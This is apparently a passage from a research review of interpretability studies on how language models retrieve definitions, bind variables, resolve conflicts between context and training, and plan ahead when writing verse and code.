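Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that the set of active retrieval heads changes from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at any one step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some point. Masking the heads active at each step hurt performance much more than masking the same number from a fixed list of the strongest. With 20 masked at each step, accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to zero, even though other heads began copying in their place. The comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose it by checking which heads had just found the token the model was about to write. Still, the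 results mean that a fixed list of "the retrieval heads" describes an average and may omit the heads that matter for a particular token.

The retrieval score also counts only literal copying, so it can miss cases where a model reads a function's definition to learn its return type but writes none of the definition's tokens. *DySCO* (2026) uses a broader method that selects heads by how much they attend from a question to the relevant context in realistic tasks.

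Programmers often need a model to use a definition from another file, but no mechanistic study seems to have examined retrieval across a whole repository. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they call their experiment on single GitHub files their closest proxy for it.

### Variable binding

Finding the right name isn't enough if the model also needs to know what the name stands for. Linking a variable to its value is called binding. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model on nothing else. A shortened program in their format looks like this:

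```
k = 7
m = 3
p = k
t = m
r = p
#r:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `r`. The answer is 7, reached in three steps from `r` to `p` to `k` to 7. The lines with `m` and `t` are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments and a query, with chains of one to four steps. The researchers made long distractor chains common because models in early trials had learned shortcuts, such as choosing the value of the longest chain.

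The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and trained on 450,000 programs. It learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answer with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Answer with the digit on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follow the chain of assignments |

The shortcut in the second phase worked fairly well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Training runs from six different random starts went through the same phases. The model also did about as well when the researchers kept a tenth of the variable-number pairings out of the training data, so it hadn't simply memorised them.

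To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues patched in activations from a second run, in which the chain started with a different digit. If the model switched its answer to the new digit, the patched activation carried the value.

In programs where the line-1 shortcut didn't apply, the value moved along the chain. In our example, it would go from the `7` to the `k` in `p = k`, then to the `p` in `r = p`, then to the `r` in the query, and finally to the colon, where the model gives its answer. Patching single heads showed that one head in layer 6 did most of the first step. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 did the second and third steps, and one of them took part in both. Three heads in layer 11 then carried the value to the output.

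To fetch the 7, a head at the `k` in `p = k` must find the line that defined `k`. The researchers found that the last token of each assignment held the line's variable name and its number in separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the number part between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87.08% of the time. Each of these positions therefore acts like a labelled slot in computer memory, which later heads can find by its name and read for its value.

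The model kept the old shortcut alongside this mechanism. When the answer was on line 1, it often copied that digit directly to the final colon in the earliest layers, without following the chain. This caused no visible errors on programs of the usual length. On programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on line 1 and stayed high otherwise. The model also handled chains of up to 13 steps well if the answer came after the first two lines. The nearly perfect accuracy on the test set therefore did not show that the model used two methods, one of which failed on programs of unfamiliar length. The patching results were weaker for four-step chains, where the signal disappeared after the second assignment, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

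Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered only 30.87% of the assigned variables' values, and the full set just 8.9% of the time. The more likely explanation is that each line stores its own value and no single position stores them all. Wu and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the model tracks only the variables it needs, but the query comes last and earlier positions can't attend to it, so the model has no information about which chain matters while it processes the assignments. If larger models also spread values across lines, that may be one reason probes have had so little success reading the running state of realistic programs.

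Evidence from larger models comes from prose. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", followed by a question such as "What does Joe love?". They found three ways of getting the answer:

- **By position:** Joe is in the second pair, so fetch the item from the second pair.
- **By word:** find the pair that contains "Joe" and fetch the other item.
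- **By pointer:** use a reference to "jam" itself, which an earlier step has already looked up. Models need this for questions like "Who loves jam?", because "Joe" comes before "jam" and so can't store anything about it.

The researchers patched activations between prompts in which the three methods would give three different answers. With 20 groups in the list, position decided the answer for groups near the start and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the position signal often led to a neighbouring group. A formula combining all three methods matched the probabilities of one 2-billion-parameter model with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler almost eliminated the position signal for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models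 often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

A settings file with 20 similar assignments in a row looks a lot like one of these lists. A model that misreads such a file might pick the value from a nearby line, but the experiment didn't include code.

### When the context contradicts memory

In all these experiments, the answer came from the context. Programmers often need a model to use context that contradicts what it learned in training, such as when a library has renamed a function or changed its parameters. Most of the evidence on whether the model then follows the context or its training is behavioural.

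*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested models on programs that began with a line swapping the names of two built-in Python functions, such as `len` and `print`. Correct code after that line would use each name for the other function. Models didn't adjust to the swap, and larger models did worse. Few real programs do this, so a strong expectation that `len` means length usually helps.

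Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 real changes made to eight Python libraries after the models' training data ended. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are old by now. Given a short description of the change, they made some use of the new interface in 74.64% of answers, and 42.55% of those answers ran. With full documentation, the figures rose to 92.87% and 66.36%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share that ran to about 74%.

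Changes to existing functions were harder than removals or additions. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of the answers that used a changed function ran. The most common failure was calling the right function but ignoring the change to its parameters. *Hammer* (2024) describes the same error in models that call software tools. A model that has learned to give `timeout` as a whole number of seconds may keep doing so after the definition changes to require text such as "10s".

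Not all of these failures come from old knowledge overriding the prompt. Nearly half of the remaining crashes in Ashik and colleagues' study were unrelated to the change, and many of the functions were new, so there was no old version for the models to reproduce. Models can also rely too much on the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment outside coding in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible but conflicting information.

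Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, looked at such conflicts inside models writing code. They let three Llama 3 models solve short Python tasks, then repeated each task with a notice about something the model had used. The notice said that a function or operator no longer existed, or that a function now had `new_` in front of its name. These are the shares of answers that followed the notice:

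| Notice | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 5% | 16% | 17% |
| Function renamed | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Operator removed | 5% | 8% | 11% |

Here the larger models followed the context more often, the opposite of the result with swapped names. But even the 8B model usually kept its original code, and in 14% of the renaming cases it used both the old name and the new one. The notices were rather implausible, which may have made the models less likely to follow them.

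Bae and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the first token of each answer to detect whether the model was relying on its memory or on the notice. The probes' accuracy on code reached nearly 100% within the first several layers. However, the dataset contained 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones, so the probes may have learned to recognise the wording of a false notice rather than which source the model was using.

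In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, then applied them to code. The probe at one layer of the 8B model reached 80.65% accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that larger models have a more general representation of conflict. Most other layers stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. A more flexible probe scored 50% at the layer with the high score, and one layer of the 3B model scored only 28%. Because so many layers were tested, one high score is weak evidence for a general representation.

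Steering did little to settle the matter. When Bae and colleagues steered the 8B model towards following the notice, it worked in 10.5% of the cases where the model had not already followed it on tasks based on HumanEval, and in 5.7% on tasks based on MBPP. Their best result for a direction carried over from the factual questions was 12.6%. They describe this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but their results table gives it as the plain success rate and lists no random directions. They also cite work on question answering in which switching off certain "memory heads" or "context heads" changed how a model responded to a conflict. A similar experiment on code could test whether the heads that retrieve a new definition fail to do so, or whether they retrieve it but recall from training outweighs it.

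## What counts as planning ahead, and do language models do it?

A function that averages a list of numbers might begin like this:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
```

The line `total = 0` is useful only if a later line adds something to `total`. A model could write the same code by planning or by improvising. It is planning if it already represents the later loop when it writes `total = 0` and that representation is partly why it writes the line. It is improvising if it writes `total = 0` because that line often follows such a heading, and then writes a loop because loops often follow `total = 0`.

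Although a model's basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token, that training can also favour computing something early because it will help later. This is possible because attention lets later positions read what the model computed at earlier ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the pressure to plan may be weak because, during training, the model always continues from the real text, never from its own output. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so failing to look ahead causes an error on only one token.

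Many models now write out a plan before they answer, and anyone can read it. It is harder to find out whether they also have plans that exist only in their activations.

### Predicting later text from activations

The simplest evidence comes from probes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had produced any of its answer, and trained small neural networks to predict properties of the whole answer. They used four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes beat chance at predicting the length of the answer, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also beat chance on datasets they had not been trained on. The models did much worse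 than the probes when asked to estimate the length of their own answers.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes partway through the answers. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan and then writes more locally. However, they had trained the probes at the end of the prompt, so the probes may have missed information that was present in a different form in the middle of the answer.

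How far ahead this kind of information reaches depends on the task. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when two models generated random samples, their activations predicted upcoming tokens much less well as the distance increased. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the horizon in small models that they trained on artificial tasks. They compressed the activations over a whole prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for the activation from which the model later chose each token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, A and B:

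I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of codes. The result would be log 2, or one bit, if A and B each had two equally common values that always matched, and zero if they were unrelated.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by ten tokens ahead. The model also had to find routes through a network of numbered points. On short routes, which had two intermediate points, the prompt's activations instead contained more information about the second of these than about the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the destination.

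Each network had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its activations over the prompt still contained 7.60 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. Training models to predict several tokens at once did not consistently change any of these results.

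All of this evidence is observational, because the researchers read the activations without changing them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model would only need to add 2 to the last number.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the result about story animals with an intervention. They took two prompts that led to different animals and, at every layer, copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into the last token of the other. If the information the probe had found there determined the animal, the animal should have switched. It switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually it did not change at all. The text before the animal was also not very specific to it. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but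 many other animals could be small and curious.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Suppose a model has read n tokens and represents some later token or concept, t. The model is planning if this representation meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
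- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write the earlier text that makes t fit.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't cause it to write "is". In the averaging function, backward planning would mean that a representation of the later loop caused the model to write `total = 0`.

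### The "rabbit" couplet

The best-known test of both conditions is a poetry experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In the attribution graph, features for the rhyming sound were active on "it", the last word of the first line. They activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, and the "rabbit" features then promoted that word at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without a target until features for the rhyme and the subject combined at the end to favour "rabbit".

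Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model much more likely to end with another rhyme, such as "habit". Injecting a "green" feature from a different poem could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme at all. The same change had no effect when they made it at any other token.

The features also influenced the middle of the line. When the researchers traced the word "like", they found a path from "rabbit" through features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. This is evidence of backward as well as forward planning, since the same representation affected both the last word and the words leading up to it.

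In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Some of these lines clearly build towards the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, about a bot called Claude, injecting "green" gave "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words don't lead up to "green". The 70% therefore measures forward planning, and the rate of backward planning may be lower.

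The experiment shows that a language model can plan a line of verse, but it is weak evidence of how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. The researchers also describe their published examples as success cases. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

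### Planning one word ahead

To see how planning changes with a model's size, Hanna and Ameisen turned to Qwen-3, a family of open models. They wrote three tasks in which a short word has to agree with one that comes after it:

| Choice | What the prompt asks for | Correct choice | Later word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | The job of a person who looks after financial records | an | accountant |
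| "is" or "are" | How many of five dogs remain after four have gone | is | 1 |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish for "the") | The sea animal that has eight tentacles | el | pulpo (octopus) |

All five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models also chose "a" in every case that needed "an". The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

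On the verb task, the 8B and 14B models chose "is" correctly every time, while smaller models made errors such as "there are 1 dog". These smaller models had computed the number but had not used it to choose the verb. The Spanish task was harder for all the models, and none chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time.

The attribution graphs for the 14B model showed a likely mechanism. At the end of the prompt about financial records, features for "accountant" were active, and they activated other features that promoted "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the later word to zero in cases a model had got right, and "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on cases that needed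 "a", probably because the models favour "a" by default.

The "accountant" features raise the score of "an" at least partly through intermediate features, because the effects were much weaker when the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. A remaining objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible for "is 1", where boosting the features for the later number also worked. On the Spanish task, however, the researchers found few features for the later word, and changing them had little effect.

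This is good evidence of planning, but over a very short distance. It also seems to depend on the prompt. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models towards a different answer at the end of a question, for example from "elephant" to "whale". This also shifted the article from "an" towards "a" in every model, even those with 1 billion parameters. Their prompts began with two worked examples, one using each article, which may have made the choice easier for small models.

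### Planning a whole line

Rhyming couplets need a longer plan, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of one. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen models complete the couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. In most of its attribution graphs, the rhyme had little influence until late in the second line. Then features that signal the end of a line is near directed attention back to the end of the first line, retrieving the rhyming sound.

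At the end of the first line, the researchers next suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, then had the model fill it in while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had worded the steered lines to lead to that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing them. Steering had changed the wording, but the model produced the new rhyme no more often than when completing lines written without it.

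The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model finished writing "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted features like this while models continued simple stories. In the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and had earlier wording adapted to that word.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about whether models plan rhymes. They made steering vectors from first lines with different rhymes and added them at a single token while a model wrote the couplet. Steering Gemma2 9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word from the intended rhyme family more often than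 chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

The researchers conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan ahead, but part of their evidence has a simpler explanation. In every model, steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Changing the sound represented there is much like changing the word in the prompt, so it would also change the rhyme in a model that didn't plan and looked back at that word only when it needed a rhyme.

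Their test of filling in the last word is better evidence, because it depends on the wording of the second line. But a model could settle on "light" only a few words before writing "bathed in a golden". In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering's effect in the examples studied, and they usually mattered towards the end of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen's negative result also has a weakness, because their rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them. Their steering may therefore have been too incomplete to reveal a plan. In both studies, the evidence for planning is stronger in larger models, and the results differ mainly on how much small models plan.

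### A rhyme that is present but unused

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan was at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for the same thing in three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first word of the second line. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models were storing something specific to the rhyme.

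Ma and Rui then used activation patching to find out whether the models relied on it. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and counted how often the couplet ended with a rhyme for "fear". With activations copied at every layer, the results for the largest models were:

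| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In every other model, including the smaller Gemma-3 models, patching there produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models got it from the last word of the first line and did not use the information at the line break. With probes alone, researchers would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break.

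When the researchers patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped having much effect at around layer 30, where patching the line break began to have an effect. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Copying only the information that passed through these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%.

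### Why do the models differ?

Size alone doesn't explain these results. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also worked well in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. So a model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break, but one with 70 billion does not. Tokenization can't fully explain the results either. Gemma models have a separate token for the line break, while Qwen and Llama combine it with the comma before it. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also have the separate token and don't rely on it. Nobody has yet identified what in the design or training of the two Gemma models makes the difference.

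Other models may also plan in ways this test would miss. Ma and Rui tested for forward planning from one position by measuring whether the final rhyme changed, but they did not test whether the words leading up to it had adapted. A model that reads the rhyming sound from the first line could still choose a target word halfway through the second line and write towards it. Conversely, Gemma-3-27B might use the line break only to store a sound for later. The answer to whether a model plans can therefore depend on how far ahead researchers look, where they intervene and whether they test the intermediate words.

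Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piece by piece, starting with common cases where planning improves their predictions most. This would explain why Qwen-3 14B plans for "an accountant" but hardly at all for a couplet. It also fits the contrast that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found between grammar and finding routes. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, we can infer little about planning in code from evidence of planning in poetry. Ma and Rui list code completion among the tasks still to try with their method, and the tests of planning on MBPP used a model with only 2 billion parameters.

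### What about frontier models?

There is little causal evidence from the strongest commercial models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as a lightweight model, and its current models are far more capable. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic's NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion* reports that the company's natural language autoencoders showed the later Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a line with "rabbit". Dubach writes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the researchers tested this by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the decoded plan. But this was the same couplet about the carrot, which had been public since March 2025, so the newer model may have seen it in training.

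The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models will plan further ahead, but given the Llama result, we can't assume that they will all do it in the same way. Training methods may matter too. Coding models now receive a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for the results of text they wrote themselves. A bad early choice then affects everything that follows, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan.

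None of these experiments isolated that effect. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In the Qwen family, the base models did slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned models did much better at choosing "is".

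## Do models plan ahead when they write code?

Looking ahead is often useful when writing code. For example, an import at the top of a file or an extra parameter in a function's heading is useful only because of code that comes later. The main causal evidence on whether models do look ahead in such cases comes from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They studied the small open model Gemma-2-2B and concluded that it plans on some MBPP tasks and improvises on others, though this conclusion depends heavily on what they count as a plan.

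### Two tests for a plan

Suppose the model is about to write a token yₙ and will later write another token yₘ. Nainani and colleagues look for sparse autoencoder features, at some layer and some position before yₙ, that represent yₘ and also affect yₙ. A feature with direction d must pass two tests.

Future-token encoding applies the logit lens to d, and yₘ must be among the K tokens with the highest scores:

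yₘ is in the top K of U d

In the worked examples, K is 10. To test precursor influence, the researchers steer the model by subtracting d at the feature's layer and position (x → x − αd), then let it continue. The test requires yₙ to change, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ to change, and yₘ to disappear from the output.

In the averaging function, for example, a feature at the line break before `total = 0` might favour `for`. The feature would count as planning if subtracting it made the model write something other than `total` and no loop followed, but as improvisation if subtracting it had an effect only immediately before `for`.

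The model has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and position (the paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be a slip). The researchers narrow these down in four steps:

1. They find a circuit for yₙ, the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when they set all the others to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
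2. They keep the features that favour some later token in the output, and group those that favour the same token into clusters of about 50.
3. They steer each whole cluster at several strengths and check for precursor influence, setting aside any output that turns into nonsense.
4. For the clusters that pass, they work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where the intervention still removes yₘ.

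### Three programs

One MBPP task is to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. The instruction-tuned model wrote

```
return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second item in each pair. Features promoting "1" were already active at `sorted`, before the model wrote the comma after `marks`. When the researchers subtracted these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma. This produced `sorted(marks)`, which sorts by the name of the subject and fails the tests. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model had written the comma because it was planning to write the "1".

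Another task asks for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model correctly wrote

```
return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6
```

Suppressing features for "2" before the opening bracket changed this to

```
return tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1
```

This function calls itself with smaller and smaller numbers but in the end returns n. For a pyramid with five layers, it returns 5 instead of 35.

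In the last case, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, such as 321 from 1, 2 and 3. Its code first called `digits.sort()` and then joined the digits from last to first. Features for "sort" were active in layer 17 at the indentation before `digits.sort()`. Without them, the model wrote a loop that returned the largest single digit, 3.

### How often did the model plan?

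The researchers took the first 60 MBPP tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, although an appendix gives the number of tasks as 120. They classed 13 of the 60 (22%) as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The count excludes tasks the model failed, where a plan might have been missing or wrong. The researchers also found both planning and improvisation within a single task, even on successive tokens, but they give no rule for combining these into one label.

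They describe three of the cases they labelled "can't say". In one, features for `for` seemed to influence an earlier `==`, but the word "for" was already in the prompt, so the model might just have been attending to it. In another, suppressing the minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks. In the third, the target was an opening bracket that was already in the prompt, and suppressing it made the model repeat "the".

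The rule against counting words that appear in the prompt probably lowers the count of plans, because it excludes much of a program, including brackets, common keywords and argument names. It also affects which plans the method can find. In the task about marks, a programmer would say that the plan was to sort, but "sort" can't count because the request contains it. The digits "1" and "2" counted in the first two cases only because the example tests in those prompts happened not to include them.

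### Are these features plans?

A serious problem with the tetrahedral case is that the earliest "planning" feature appears before the word "tetrahedral". It was in layer 0 at the word "find", in the request to "find the nth tetrahedral number". Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at "find" can't depend on later words. Another MBPP prompt in the study, about tuples divisible by k, is identical up to and including "find", so the activations at that word must be the same in both tasks and can't contain a plan for the tetrahedral formula.

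Subtracting a direction at "find" can still change the program, because later positions attend to that word. But this is an effect of the vector the researchers put in, and doesn't show that the model had stored a plan there. The model may have formed a real plan for "2" at some later position, since the search reports only the earliest one. Even so, the method accepted a position where a plan was impossible, which makes its other results less convincing. (The appendix lists the suppressed token in this case as "1", but this is probably a misprint, because the altered program still contains two 1s.)

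The feature in the sorting task was also in layer 0, at `sorted`. By then the model had read the whole request, and one layer of attention could have brought in something about the "second value". A simpler explanation is that `sorted` often comes shortly before `x[1]` in public code, and the feature may reflect that association. Asking the model to sort by the third value could test this. The program would still need the comma but not the "1", so a feature for "1" that stayed active at `sorted` would not be a plan. Nainani and colleagues report no such test.

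The "sort" feature is a better candidate for planning. It appeared in a later layer, after the model had read the whole task, and when it was suppressed, the model wrote a coherent program that took a different approach. But `sort` comes only two tokens after `digits`, so this is planning about as far ahead as in the "an accountant" example.

The steering test has a more general weakness. Any intervention that makes the model write a different program will tend to change the next token and those after it, and remove the target. For example, once the model has closed the bracket after `marks`, `x[1]` can't follow. Hanna and Ameisen compared their planning features with random ones and found that setting random features to zero sometimes harmed performance too. Nainani and colleagues report no such comparison, so we don't know how many random clusters would have passed the test.

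The number of plans found also depends partly on the range of steering strengths (α) tried. Trying several strengths gives each cluster several chances to pass, but steering too strongly produces nonsense, which moves the case to "can't say". The researchers subtracted the directions with α at 60 or 80 in the three planning cases, and at 80 or 100 in the "can't say" cases. They don't say how these values compare with the features' normal activity.

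It also depends on K. A circuit of 25,000 features with ten top tokens each has 250,000 top-token entries, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Even if the entries were random, each token would appear about once on average, and common ones such as "1" may appear far more often. Some matches are therefore probably coincidences. The researchers found features that passed both tests even though only one of their ten top tokens was related to the task. A smaller K would exclude some of these features but might also exclude real plans.

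### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nainani and colleagues then gave the same 24 tasks to the base model. It solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the two groups weren't matched for difficulty, so the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

The base model failed the tetrahedral task by writing the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). It had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, and when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. This is the most persuasive intervention in the study, because a random change is much more likely to break a program than to fix it. The base model also failed the task about digits, where it had features for "max" and the instruction-tuned model had features for "sort". When the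 researchers suppressed the "sort" features, the instruction-tuned model wrote the same wrong program as the base model.

The researchers infer from this that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited to a few examples and relies on the same doubtful labels. They also used autoencoders trained on the base model to analyze both models, so some differences may arise because the autoencoders fit the instruction-tuned model less well.

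### Plans for algorithms and interfaces

Even a perfect version of this method would find only plans for single tokens, whereas programmers mostly plan at a higher level. They choose an algorithm, such as a closed formula or a recursion, or an interface (the functions and arguments that other code will use). The same algorithm can be written with different tokens, so a programmer who decides to sort some digits might write `digits.sort()`, `sorted(digits)` or a sorting loop. Different algorithms can also share a token. The tetrahedral formula needs a "2", but so does a correct recursion, which adds n(n + 1)/2 at each step. Suppressing "2" could therefore have blocked both approaches, leaving the model with a wrong one.

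An early intervention that made a model switch from one working algorithm to another would be better evidence that the model had planned its algorithm. The altered programs failed their tests in all three main cases, so those cases don't provide this evidence. MBPP is also poorly suited to testing whether models plan interfaces, because its example tests already specify the function's name and arguments.

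For larger models and programs, the evidence on internal plans comes from probes. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe of the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt could predict, before the model wrote any code, whether that code would pass its tests. Prompt length also predicted this better than chance, but the probe remained predictive after controlling for length. Such a probe may be detecting how difficult the model estimates the task to be, which the model could estimate without having chosen an algorithm.

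*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* extends this to agents, which are models that work on a codebase over many steps by reading files, making edits and running tests. The researchers recorded 22,714 runs by two open models on real software tasks and trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests at the current step or a later one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, scored 0.77 and 0.82 on two benchmarks for the current program, and about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later.

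This "latent programming horizon", as the researchers call it, may have little to do with planning. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, and the label for each step stayed the same until the next edit. A probe that detected only whether the current program worked would therefore often be right about the program 25 steps later. The researchers' comparison with probes trained on shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, and they didn't test whether the agents used this information to choose their edits.

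No published study seems to have repeated Nainani and colleagues' kind of intervention on code in a much larger model.

### When the plan is written out

Many coding models now do much of their planning in text. In one example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B used 1,496 tokens to choose a method and 1,541 to draft code before it gave its answer. Coding agents can also write a plan for the user to review. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plan mode lets the model read and explore a project but normally blocks edits until the user approves its plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

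These plans cover units larger than a token, but they don't often cover interface design. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects. The files most often listed the steps to carry out, the files to change and the tests to run. The researchers found none in which the agent explored alternative designs.

A written plan is much easier to test than an internal one, because researchers can replace it and see whether the code changes. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had one model write a short numbered plan, without any code, and another write the program from it. They turned off the models' optional reasoning modes. These are some of the shares of 175 competition-style problems that the models solved:

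| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | Plan by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 28% | 52% |
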